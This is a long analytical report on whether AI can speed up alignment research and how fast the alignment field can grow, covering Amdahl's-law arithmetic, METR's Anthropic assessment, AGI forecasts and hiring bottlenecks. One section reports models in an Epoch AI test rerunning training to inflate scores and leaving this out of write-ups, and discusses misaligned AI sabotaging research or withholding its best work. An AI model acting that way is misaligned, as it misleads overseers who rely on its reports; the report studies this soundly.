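Owen and Bye (2026) point out in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the leading AI companies now say they are building automated AI researchers. The companies mean AI research in general, not just alignment. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In an amended stock market filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. Meeting the threshold doesn't show that alignment research has sped up by the same amount.

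### The thirtyfold figure

Kidd's target of 9,000 people depends on the thirtyfold speed-up he attributed to Ryan Greenblatt. That figure describes what a certain kind of AI might make possible. It isn't a measurement, and it has no date.

Greenblatt expected much less from the AI of 2026, forecasting a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Both figures can be right, since they concern different systems and perhaps different quantities. But a planner should not use the figure of 30 for work that has to start now.

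### Faster tasks, projects and fields

AI may finish a single task, such as writing the code for an experiment, 30 times faster than a person. The whole project speeds up by less, because someone still has to choose the question, wait for the training runs and make sense of the results. A field's rate of progress is different again, because it depends on computing power as well as labour and tends to slow as researchers use up the easier ideas.

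The formula for getting from tasks to projects is known to computer engineers as Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of s and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project speeds up by:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose AI makes 80% of the work 30 times faster. In a project that used to take 100 days, the other 20% still takes 20 days, and the part that AI speeds up takes 80/30, or 2.7 days. The project now takes 22.7 days, so it goes 4.4 times faster. Using 4.4 instead of 30 in Kidd's calculation raises his target from 9,000 people to about 61,000.

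| Share of work AI speeds up | Whole project if AI is 10 times faster | If 30 times faster | If instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 1.9 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 4.4 times | 5 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 7.7 times | 10 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 12 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 23 times | 100 times |

Beyond a certain point, making AI faster hardly helps. If AI could do its 80% of the work instantly, Kidd's target would fall only from 61,000 to 54,000. Extending the thirtyfold speed-up from 80% of the work to 90% would lower the target to 35,000. For a whole project to go 30 times faster, AI has to do nearly 97% of it, even if AI takes no time.

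The formula assumes that every project needs the same mix of work as before. Thomas Kwa, of the AI evaluation group METR, considered this case in a post about Anthropic's code output. A reader pointed out that if half of researchers' time originally went to things other than coding, and research needs both in fixed proportions, faster coding can at most double the amount of code. A bigger rise would mean that the other half had sped up too, that researchers were replacing some of their thinking with extra experiments, or that much of the new code was of little use. Another reader could test product ideas more quickly than before but found good ones about as often, which suggests that extra code may not bring many extra discoveries.

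Cotra, who also works at METR, infers the speed-up of researchers from the progress of their whole field. AI capabilities improve as developers use more computing power for training and find better algorithms. If computing power grows at its old rate, doubling the overall rate of progress requires algorithms to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

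Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, so with fixed computing power, progress grows as the square root of labour. Improving algorithms two or three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour. The necessary speed-up also keeps growing, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra guesses, with great uncertainty, that Anthropic's researchers now work about ten times as fast as they would without AI. The company's staff informally put the figure at 12 times.

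In this model, Kidd's target depends heavily on what Greenblatt's 30 refers to. If it is a speed-up of labour, and each researcher has as much computing power as before, each completes only √30, or about 5.5, times as much research. Kidd's target would then be 49,000. For researchers to complete 30 times as much, AI would have to speed up their labour 900-fold.

Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up of labour to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. That is worth more than ten times as many staff, because a larger staff would have to coordinate. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people. Such a speed-up is also the best answer to Soares's worry about serial time. If AI made every step ten times faster, a 25-year project that can't be divided among people would take two and a half years. But AI may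 speed up the slow conceptual steps much less than coding.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them are weak evidence. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research showing that such answers are badly calibrated. Informal reports of a 12-fold speed-up probably deserve even less weight.

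The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR carried it out. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and conducted about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use AI models for free.

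METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that the company tunes its models less to benchmarks than other developers do.

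METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the old pace, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, though other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Cotra says this includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, so outsiders cannot check that attribution.

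AP (2026) reported the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. A reader could easily take that to mean that its researchers work twice as fast, which by Cotra's reasoning is far too low. A planner who puts one of these figures into Kidd's calculation can get almost any target, depending on what the figure measures:

| Speed-up used | What it measures | Researchers needed |
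|---|---|---|
| 30 | Kidd's assumption for every safety researcher | 9,000 |
| 12 | Anthropic staff's informal estimate of their own speed-up | 22,500 |
| 10 | Cotra's estimate of the speed-up in labour | 27,000 |
| 4.4 | A thirtyfold speed-up on 80% of the work | 61,000 |
| 1.9 | METR's estimate from AECI | 142,000 |
| 1 | No AI help | 270,000 |

The AECI figure is about AI capabilities, so using it for alignment assumes that the two kinds of research speed up equally. Most alignment researchers also lack Anthropic's advantages. On McAleese's list, 519 of the 604 technical FTEs were outside Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Researchers outside those companies generally have less computing power and no access to unreleased models.

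Tom Davidson's forecast supplied the three years in Kidd's calculation. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues from METR's finding that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace without running short of computing power for experiments. That rules out the view that experiments would hold up progress from the start. A shortage could still slow progress later, which Davidson always considered more plausible.

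### What Google and OpenAI report

Google reached a different conclusion about its own research in *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), a safety report on a new model. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that the company found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Argon scored above the trend, but Google attributed that to more computing power and organisational investment.

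A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes this as AI helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve its successors. AI could be giving this help even if the pace of progress hasn't changed. If ideas are getting harder to find, a lab needs more and more labour just to keep progress steady, and AI may have supplied some of it. So Google's steady index is good evidence that the pace hasn't doubled, but weaker evidence that its researchers get little help from AI.

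OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers how much its researchers use AI agents, how they spend their time, how much code they change, how many experiments they run, and the company's score on a capabilities index. Only the index measures progress directly, since a team can run many more experiments without learning much more.

### Giving AI a whole research problem

The companies' figures describe people working with AI. Leike's plan eventually needs AI that can run a project by itself, and in 2026 several groups tested how close AI was to doing that.

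Owen and Bye report a test by the research group Epoch AI in which AI models had to invent a training method as good as a recent one by human researchers. In the human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models in the main test had never seen the paper on it. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

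Neither came close to matching the human method. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also made training much slower. After adjusting for the slowdown and excluding gains from repeated runs, it achieved 15%, apparently by copying techniques Sol already knew. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Two newer models also failed to match the published human method, even though they had probably learned about it in training. Epoch AI tested only one invention, but the newer models' results suggest that carrying out a research idea is also hard for AI, not just thinking of one.

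In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published their findings about. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results.

METR's tests show a similar gap. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that public models can complete half the time tasks with checkable answers that take skilled people up to 27 hours. This task length has been doubling about every 3.6 months. Models did worse on tasks that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people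 at scoring philosophical arguments.

Designing evaluations is the closest of these tasks to alignment research. About 100 of the people on McAleese's list work at organisations that mainly test AI models. METR's result suggests that AI can't yet replace them in deciding what to test, though it may save them a lot of time building and running the tests.

Epoch AI also tested six models on its own research work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and prefer their own output to better human work. A model with those habits could still be a useful assistant, so the results are better evidence of how far away an alignment MVP is than of how much AI helps people now.

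### Proofs that a machine can check

AI has done far better in mathematics. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Lance Fortnow (October 2026) writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, Anthropic (October 2026) presented its own refutation, based on an algorithm that an internal model found with no human input.

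In November both companies released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs have Lean versions.

On Olah's scale, P vs. NP stands for problems that more labour may not solve. It is still open, but AI has now settled two closely related questions that people had failed to answer for decades. Someone who thinks alignment depends on a new idea therefore has less reason than before to assume that a person must find it.

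Mathematicians also don't have to trust the AI that wrote a proof. If Lean accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, whatever the model's motives, and a failed attempt wastes little except computing power. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) says that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 problems and then posted manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of them. A success rate of around one in ten is extremely useful when there is a reliable check.

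AI research proposals are much less useful without a reliable way to tell which ones are right. Suppose one in ten is right, and reviewers accept 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, they accept 90 right ones and 180 wrong ones, so two thirds of what they accept is wrong. If AI wrote ten times as many proposals, that proportion would stay the same and the reviewers would have ten times as much to read.

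Lean can help with alignment only where researchers can state formally what they want to prove. They can do this for some properties of some algorithms, but nobody has formally stated what it means for an AI system to do what people intend. A correct proof about the wrong property could make a dangerous system look safe.

### Empirical and conceptual research

Most alignment research is harder to check than a Lean proof but easier to check than a philosophical argument. Carlsmith sorts research by how people can judge it. Some of it aims to improve a metric, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks. What he calls empirical alignment research is more like ordinary science, in which researchers run experiments, argue about what the results mean, and test rival interpretations with further experiments. He thinks people have a good record of judging such work, so he is fairly optimistic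 about automating it.

Carlsmith is more worried about conceptual alignment research, which people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it. It includes proposals that nobody can test yet, theories of agency, and overall arguments that a system is safe. Philosophy and futurism have the same problem, and their experts keep disagreeing for generations. In 2025 he already considered leading AI models better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates. But METR later found that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which suggests that AI can't yet be relied on to judge such work either.

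If 80% of alignment research is empirical, and AI makes that part 30 times faster without helping with the rest, alignment research as a whole goes 4.4 times faster, as in the example above. Conceptual work would then take up 88% of researchers' time instead of 20%. A planner who expected this would recruit people who can do or judge conceptual work. McAleese's list has only eight people at organisations devoted to agent foundations.

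Carlsmith expects AI to be able to do a growing share of the work. Automated empirical researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on interpretability and on ways of checking AI work. People could then use the results to decide how far to trust AI with conceptual questions. He is cautiously optimistic that an alignment MVP can be built without major conceptual advances that experiments cannot test, though he assumes that a safe superintelligence will need more conceptual work.

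Even the empirical part may not speed up as much as coding has. If the problems turn out to start in pre-training, for instance, researchers might have to repeat that stage many times in different ways, which could make computing very expensive. Examples of good work and feedback from experts also help developers train AI to do a job, but alignment is a young field with few of these examples and few experts. This is a reason to hire people even if AI will do most of the work, since an automated researcher would learn from their research and judgements.

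### Whether anyone could trust the research

The obvious objection to this plan is that an AI system doing expert-level alignment research must itself be aligned, which is the point of Dearnaley's comparison with a fox designing the hen-house. If it isn't, it may have goals of its own and a reason to do the research badly. Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that a system secretly seeking power could sabotage its research or deliberately hold back its best work. Leike's claim that evaluating research is easier than producing it helps less here, because reviewers who would notice an honest mistake may miss one that the system has hidden.

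The models in Epoch AI's test were already misleading about their research, though more clumsily. When they made no progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Their records show they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the extra runs only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye couldn't tell how much of this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. Either way, people had to check every result carefully, which makes AI less useful for research.

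In response to the objection, Leike argues that people only have to align the next generation of systems, which is much easier than aligning a superintelligence directly, and that those systems can then help align the generation after. Carlsmith agrees that the first step is probably easier, because the AI he has in mind only needs to match the best human experts and people can keep supervising it. In principle, it could keep working while they read the results, and they would step in only if they found a problem.

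People can also learn how far to trust a system by studying it on questions whose answers they can check. But Carlsmith says a system hiding its aims could behave well on exactly those questions, so he wants early automated research to concentrate on detecting and preventing this deception. If that research showed that the problem could not be solved in time, the finding might still persuade people to stop building more powerful systems.

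Trustworthy AI researchers would not be enough if they arrived too late or had too few resources. AI companies have clearer measures of success for making models more capable than for aligning them, so they may automate capabilities research first. A company could also have an alignment MVP but give it too little computing power, money or staff. Carlsmith considers these failures extremely serious and says he has no fancy response to them. Someone has to do the work and make time for it, so he thinks holding back AI capabilities remains extremely important.

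## Whether the field can grow fast enough

Even if AI does most alignment research, people have to build the first systems that do it and judge those systems' work. The Manhattan and Apollo comparisons gave targets of 1,400 and 9,000 researchers with thirtyfold AI help, and 90,000 for a workforce as large as Apollo's. Whether the field can reach any of these targets in time depends on when AGI arrives and how quickly organisations can take on new people and train some of them to lead.

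### Forecasts of AGI

Kidd expected AGI in 2031 when he gave his talk in 2024. Some well-known forecasters now expect it much sooner, including the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in the project's November *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development a good deal. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also see a 35 to 65% chance that before 2028 AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is a higher bar than AGI.

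In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). An automated coder is AI so useful that an AGI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's forecasts had shortened only slightly. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, then gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

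Lifland and colleagues changed their minds mostly because of METR's report on Anthropic. They took it to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, and even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. Simple extrapolations now put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data. The group published in a hurry and admits its modelling may contain errors, though it doubts they would change the conclusion.

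In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also worries that some people are treating 2027 as the expected date for superintelligence when it is only a possibility.

As recently as January 2026, Kidd was preparing for a later date, and he gave 2033 as his central estimate in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. Metaculus forecasters then expected AI to pass the two-hour Turing test in mid-2033, with about a 20% chance of AGI by 2028. The forecast he relied on was two years later than it had been in 2024, while the AI Futures Project has since settled on about 2027. Some of that difference comes from definitions, since an AI could take over AI research before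 it could assemble a model car.

Recent forecasts have usually underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI company leaders were a little too optimistic, but allowing six to 18 months for whatever they promised in six would have worked well. This is a reason not to rely on 2033. It is weaker evidence for 2027, because a forecast that has just moved by a year or more may already have corrected for the underestimate.

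A planner also has to decide which event is the deadline. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that letting a misaligned one build its successors would leave people in an extremely bad position. For anyone who agrees, the deadline is when AI takes over AI research, even if AI that can do every other job comes later. The calculations below use the end of 2027 and the middle of 2033 as the early and late ends of a reasonable range.

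### Years needed to reach each target

The table starts from McAleese's original total of 620 people in September 2025. Starting from his corrected figure of 604 would add less than two months to each answer.

| Target | At 21% a year | At 50% a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 4.3 years (end of 2029) | 2.0 years (autumn 2027) | 1.2 years (late 2026) |
| 9,000 | 14 years (2039) | 6.6 years (2032) | 3.9 years (2029) |
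| 90,000 | 26 years (2051) | 12 years (about 2038) | 7.2 years (late 2032) |

If the field grows 21% a year, it will miss all three targets if the deadline is the end of 2027. Growth of 50% a year would bring it to 1,400 people just in time, but only if that growth had begun in September 2025. If the field instead keeps growing at 21% through the end of 2026, it will have about 770 people and would have to grow 82% in 2027 to reach 1,400.

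If the deadline is mid-2033, the field can reach 1,400 people in time at any of these rates, and 9,000 if growth rises to 50% now. Even if the field doubled every year from now, it would not reach 90,000 until late 2033.

These dates are still too generous for the two smaller targets, because Kidd's calculation assumes that everyone is in place for three years of AI-assisted work before the deadline. For a deadline in mid-2033, the field would need its full headcount by mid-2030. It could reach 1,400 by then if it grew 19% a year, slightly slower than it grows now, but it would have to double every year to reach 9,000. For a deadline at the end of 2027, the three years began in early 2025, when the field had about 530 people, according to McAleese's trend.

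Recruitment can't increase the field's output much in a single year. A field of 770 people growing 21% would put in about 850 person-years during 2027. If it doubled instead, it would put in about 1,100, but the slower-growing field could match that if its researchers worked 1.3 times as fast. If newcomers take 18 months to make up for the time colleagues spend training them, as assumed earlier, people hired at the end of 2026 would not reach that point until mid-2028.

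Hiring therefore matters mainly if AGI comes later than the shortest forecasts, or if governments or companies delay it. The AI Futures Project assumes no such delay in its forecasts, although it wants an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Three extra years would let a field growing 21% a year become 77% larger. Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it works only when everything happens in 2027. Training new researchers is one of the few parts of a plan that becomes more valuable if the early forecasts are wrong.

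### Applicants, supervisors and money

Many people want to join the field. When Kidd spoke on The Cognitive Revolution, applications to MATS had been growing 40 to 70% a year, while he estimated that the field was growing about 25% a year. Applications to BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, were growing about 370% a year, a rate he thought could not last.

MATS has become much harder to get into as a result. According to a comment under Kidd's 2025 post *AI safety undervalues founders*, MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, the first time anyone could apply. By summer 2025 it accepted 4.3%, or about 7% of those who completed every stage.

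Research fellowships across the field expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. McAleese's trend implies only about 130 additional technical jobs that year. If Kidd's estimate of 2,000 to 4,000 FTEs for all of AI safety is right, 25% growth would add 500 to 1,000 FTEs. Some people take more than one fellowship and some leave for other work, but there are still far more trained newcomers than new jobs.

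Kidd said that 80% of the 446 people who had been through MATS by January 2026 had gone on to permanent work in AI safety, counting independent researchers who live on grants. That is about 360 people, more than half the number of technical researchers on McAleese's list. But the figure doesn't show how many researchers the programme added. Kidd explained on the podcast Into AI Safety that MATS picks the strongest applicants, not those it would change most, and many of the people it picks might have entered the field anyway.

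In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about why hiring is so difficult. They usually cited a shortage of senior people who could supervise others. Each senior person can mentor only a few juniors before quality falls, so organisations look for people who need hardly any supervision, and they can't risk a bad hire. They trust a reference from a colleague who has worked with the candidate more than they trust credentials, interviews or publications.

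Companies have tried to cope with the shortage by giving each manager more people. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that managers at OpenAI managed 10 to 20 people each, and that he believed one person on Anthropic's alignment science team managed 18. Such a team can absorb another researcher only if that person will soon be able to manage others. Hiring managers told him that they had the money and a clear need, but that applicants were not good enough.

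Besides the limits on supervision, MATS heard that internal headcount rules stopped some larger organisations from growing, even though they plainly had room to. MATS's account of these interviews is a summary of impressions, and MATS has an interest in the shortage it describes because its business is supplying researchers. It also had not formally checked how accurate the predictions in its 2024 report were.

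MATS has more mentors than it can use. For its summer 2026 programme, 275 people applied to be mentors, and it turned down about 80% of them. Kidd told Into AI Safety that at least 100 of the mentors it rejects, perhaps 150, are good enough, and that he passes their names on to other programmes. He still calls mentorship the main bottleneck in AI safety. Both can be true if many researchers can spare a few hours a week for a three-month project but could not take responsibility for a permanent employee. Even so, if 150 acceptable mentors are going unused, some of the shortage comes from how the field organises its training.

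AI is making juniors harder to place. MATS heard that senior engineers get far more out of AI coding tools because they notice badly designed code and correct it. Juniors tend to accept the code and build on it until someone has to rewrite it all. Organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for technical work and more people with the judgement to choose research directions and direct AI systems. If a lead can hand routine experiments to AI agents, they have less reason to hire a junior, who would have learned by doing them. Using agents this way would help the field now but leave fewer people ready to lead a few years later.

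Money is not yet the tightest constraint, though it would be for a much larger field. Philanthropic funders give AI safety hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and only 30 to 60 grantmakers decide where it goes. Kidd thought FAR AI, a nonprofit, paid its research scientists $100,000 to $170,000, and that most roles at METR paid over $300,000. At $150,000 to $300,000 each, 1,400 researchers would cost $210 million to $420 million a year in salaries, which today's funders and AI companies could cover together. Salaries for 9,000 would cost $1.4 billion to $2.7 billion a year, excluding computing power.

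In a forum comment, Kidd attributes the field's slow growth to a shortage of strong founders, field-builders and grantmakers, which he says has made its programmes and jobs highly elite. This adds to the explanation from the interviews, because capable leads create places for others only if they start organisations and get grants for them.

### How quickly leads can train leads

A simple model shows how much supervision limits growth. Suppose each research lead trains m new leads every k years, nobody leaves, and new leads come from nowhere else. If there are L₀ leads today, then after t years there are:

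L₀ × (1 + m)^(t/k)

The yearly growth rate cannot exceed:

(1 + m)^(1/k) − 1

| New leads per existing lead (m) | Every 2 years | Every 3 years | Every 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 26% | 19% |
| 2 | 73% | 44% | 32% |
| 4 | 124% | 71% | 50% |

There is little direct evidence on k. The main MATS programme lasts three months. About three quarters of fellows then stay for another six, and a few for twelve. Employers told MATS that three months is often too short to show whether someone can work independently or only does well under close supervision. MATS has considered a residency of one or two years for senior researchers. A PhD takes longer, and Kidd noted that Hubinger and Shlegeris, who became leads without one, had spent years at MIRI. Two to four years therefore seems a fair guess for most people, though some exceptional people take much less time.

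In the model, the field grows at about its present rate of 21 to 25% a year if each lead trains one successor every three to four years. To grow 50% a year, each lead would have to train one every 1.7 years, or two every 2.7 years. The table doesn't account for people who leave. If 10% of leads left each year, a growth ceiling of 26% would fall to 13%.

The limit applies to leads, so total headcount can grow faster for a while if each lead supervises more people. Suppose today's 770 researchers consist of 154 leads with four contributors each. If every lead took on eight contributors instead, the field would have almost 1,400 people with no new leads. But leads can double their contributors only once or twice, because nobody can supervise 40 people well. Supervising more people also leaves each lead less time to train successors, which could slow later growth.

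The model matters a great deal if the deadline is 2033, which leaves time to train two generations of leads, but it is irrelevant if the deadline is 2027, because someone who starts three years of training now won't be ready until the end of 2029. Kidd told Into AI Safety that MATS already looks for people who can become research leads or field-builders fastest, because they increase the number of others the field can absorb.

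### How the field could grow faster

Several organisations are growing much faster than the field. Kidd said on The Cognitive Revolution that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year, while FAR AI and MATS were doubling. MATS has grown from 15 scholars to 175 fellows and plans to grow tenfold again, according to the podcast BlueDot Stories. If a programme of 1,750 people placed 80% of them in the field, a single intake would supply 1,400 researchers, but there are currently far too few jobs for that many.

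One fast-growing team can noticeably change the size of the field. McAleese's list has 40 people at Anthropic. If that number tripled in a year and all the new staff came from outside the field, that alone would enlarge the field by 13%. A second tripling would add 240 people. But if the new staff came from nonprofits or other companies' safety teams, the field would be no larger, and the organisations they left would have to find replacements. An organisation's growth rate doesn't show where its new staff came from.

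The biggest group the mentor model leaves out is people who already lead research elsewhere. Someone who has run a machine-learning group knows how to plan experiments and supervise a team, and may need only months to learn the problems specific to alignment. With 154 leads in the field, 50 such arrivals a year would add about 32 percentage points to the growth in leads in the first year, more than the field's own training adds. Kidd also expects experts from other areas to produce many of the best new research ideas.

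It isn't obvious how to attract experienced people. Most fellowships aim at newcomers, and the median MATS fellow is 27. Pay is a smaller obstacle at the leading AI companies than at nonprofits. Kidd says safety staff at those companies earn the same as everybody else. According to MATS, AI companies fill many of their practical safety jobs from their own engineering teams, because those engineers know the company's systems. This gives experienced people a way to move into safety work, but it only helps organisations that already employ them.

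Research managers could also raise the limit. Kidd calls people who combine management skill with enough technical knowledge "amplifiers", and told Into AI Safety that finding more of them is the easiest gain the field is missing. He said they were already the most sought-after type of hire at organisations of about 10 to 30 people. If a manager takes over planning, feedback and personnel problems, a lead can direct more researchers well. Managers may also take less time to train than leads, since they don't have to come up with a research agenda.

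### Objections to growing faster

A memo that circulated in the field's early years argued against building a mass movement, because weak newcomers might publish bad ideas that the public would associate with AI safety, and because the directions chosen early could shape the field for a long time. Kidd disagreed with parts of the memo, but it persuaded him to take the choice of mentors seriously, and he now consults about 30 advisers when making that choice.

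One critic, commenting on *AI safety undervalues founders*, believes that the decline in quality has already happened. The critic says that half the people finishing MATS could not really explain why AI might be an existential risk, and that they contribute less to the field than the early cohorts did, even if they are better at machine learning. This is an impression from meeting them, not a measurement, but it fits what is known about the selection process. MATS became far more selective over those years, so if later fellows understand the risk less well, the likely reason is that mentors were choosing for other things, such as coding ability. Kidd said that selection puts little weight on breadth of knowledge, and that this may be a weakness.

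In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd argues that the field can control quality without staying small. Funders and advanced programmes can keep their standards high, forums can moderate what people post, and grantmakers can cut back if growth goes badly. He doubts that average quality would have to fall, since most smart people don't work on AI safety yet. If it did fall, he would still expect a larger field to achieve more.

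Some arithmetic shows when he would be right. Suppose the field doubles from 770 to 1,540, and the original researchers spend 30% of their time supervising the newcomers. They then do the work of 539 people. If each newcomer is 60% as productive as an original researcher, the newcomers add 462, for a total of 1,001, a gain of 30%. If newcomers are only 30% as productive, the total stays at 770. Doubling therefore increases the field's output under fairly pessimistic assumptions, but the calculation leaves out the confusion caused by bad research that others believe.

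Another worry is that training people in AI safety produces capabilities researchers, who make AI more powerful. Kidd said 98% of MATS alumni were working and 80% were working in AI safety, so about 80 people were working on something else. He didn't say how many of them were making AI more capable. Even if all 80 were, they would be a tiny addition to the people already doing that, while the 360 working in AI safety are a large part of the alignment field. The danger would be greater if a few of the 80 were exceptional, or if much of the 360's work also helps companies build stronger models.

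### Growth in capabilities research

A 2023 estimate put the number of alignment researchers at about 300 and the number of people working on machine learning at 100,000 or more, a ratio of roughly one to 300. The larger number was a guess based on the 30,000 people who attended one conference in 2021. Most people working on machine learning were not trying to build AGI, so the ratio overstates how many were bringing it closer.

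Capabilities research has probably grown faster since then. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in 2025, or 78% a year, and the number of machine-learning papers has doubled roughly every two years, or 41% a year. A reader of McAleese's 2025 count guessed from such figures that capabilities research was growing 30 to 40% a year. If the 100,000 grew 35% a year, they would reach about 310,000 by the end of 2026, or 400 for each of the 770 alignment researchers. With Kidd's broader count of 2,000 to 4,000 people, the ratio would be between 80 and 155 to one.

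The imbalance looks smaller within the leading companies. Olson counts 373 safety staff among 11,000 employees, or about 28 other employees for each safety worker. In 2023, OpenAI's team for aligning superhuman AI had about seven people in a company of 400, or about 56 others for each team member. But Olson's count covers a much wider range of safety work, and many of the 11,000 employees sell products or run offices, so we can't tell from these ratios whether alignment's share has grown.

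## How errors build up along the chain

Kidd's target of 9,000 researchers comes from three numbers: 810,000 person-years of work, a thirtyfold speed-up from AI, and three years in which to use it. All three are doubtful, and their errors compound when the numbers are combined, so the target is less certain than any of its inputs.

Suppose a planner keeps these figures as best guesses but gives each a 90% range, an interval with a 90% chance of containing the true value.

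| Input | Best guess | Possible error | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required work | 810,000 person-years | 10 times either way | 81,000 to 8.1 million |
| Speed-up | 30 | 5 times either way | 6 to 150 |
| Time left | 3 years | 2 times either way | 1.5 to 6 years |

The ranges are illustrative but not unreasonably wide. The comparisons with Apollo and Manhattan gave estimates from 12,500 to 3.6 million person-years, and METR's speed-up estimate for Anthropic, 1.9, is below the low end of the speed-up range.

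A tenfold error also has a precedent in the Manhattan Project. In *Groves on Making the Bomb*, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, recalls asking scientists in Chicago in October 1942 how accurately they could estimate the material needed for a bomb. He expected an answer like 25 or 50%, but they said within a factor of ten. Groves compared himself to a caterer who must prepare for between ten and a thousand guests.

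To combine the ranges, assume that each input is log-normal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The true value is then as likely to be more than ten times the best guess as less than a tenth of it. Assume also that the inputs are independent, so that learning that one guess was too high would tell the planner nothing about the others. The combined error is then:

exp(√((ln 10)² + (ln 5)² + (ln 2)²)) ≈ 18

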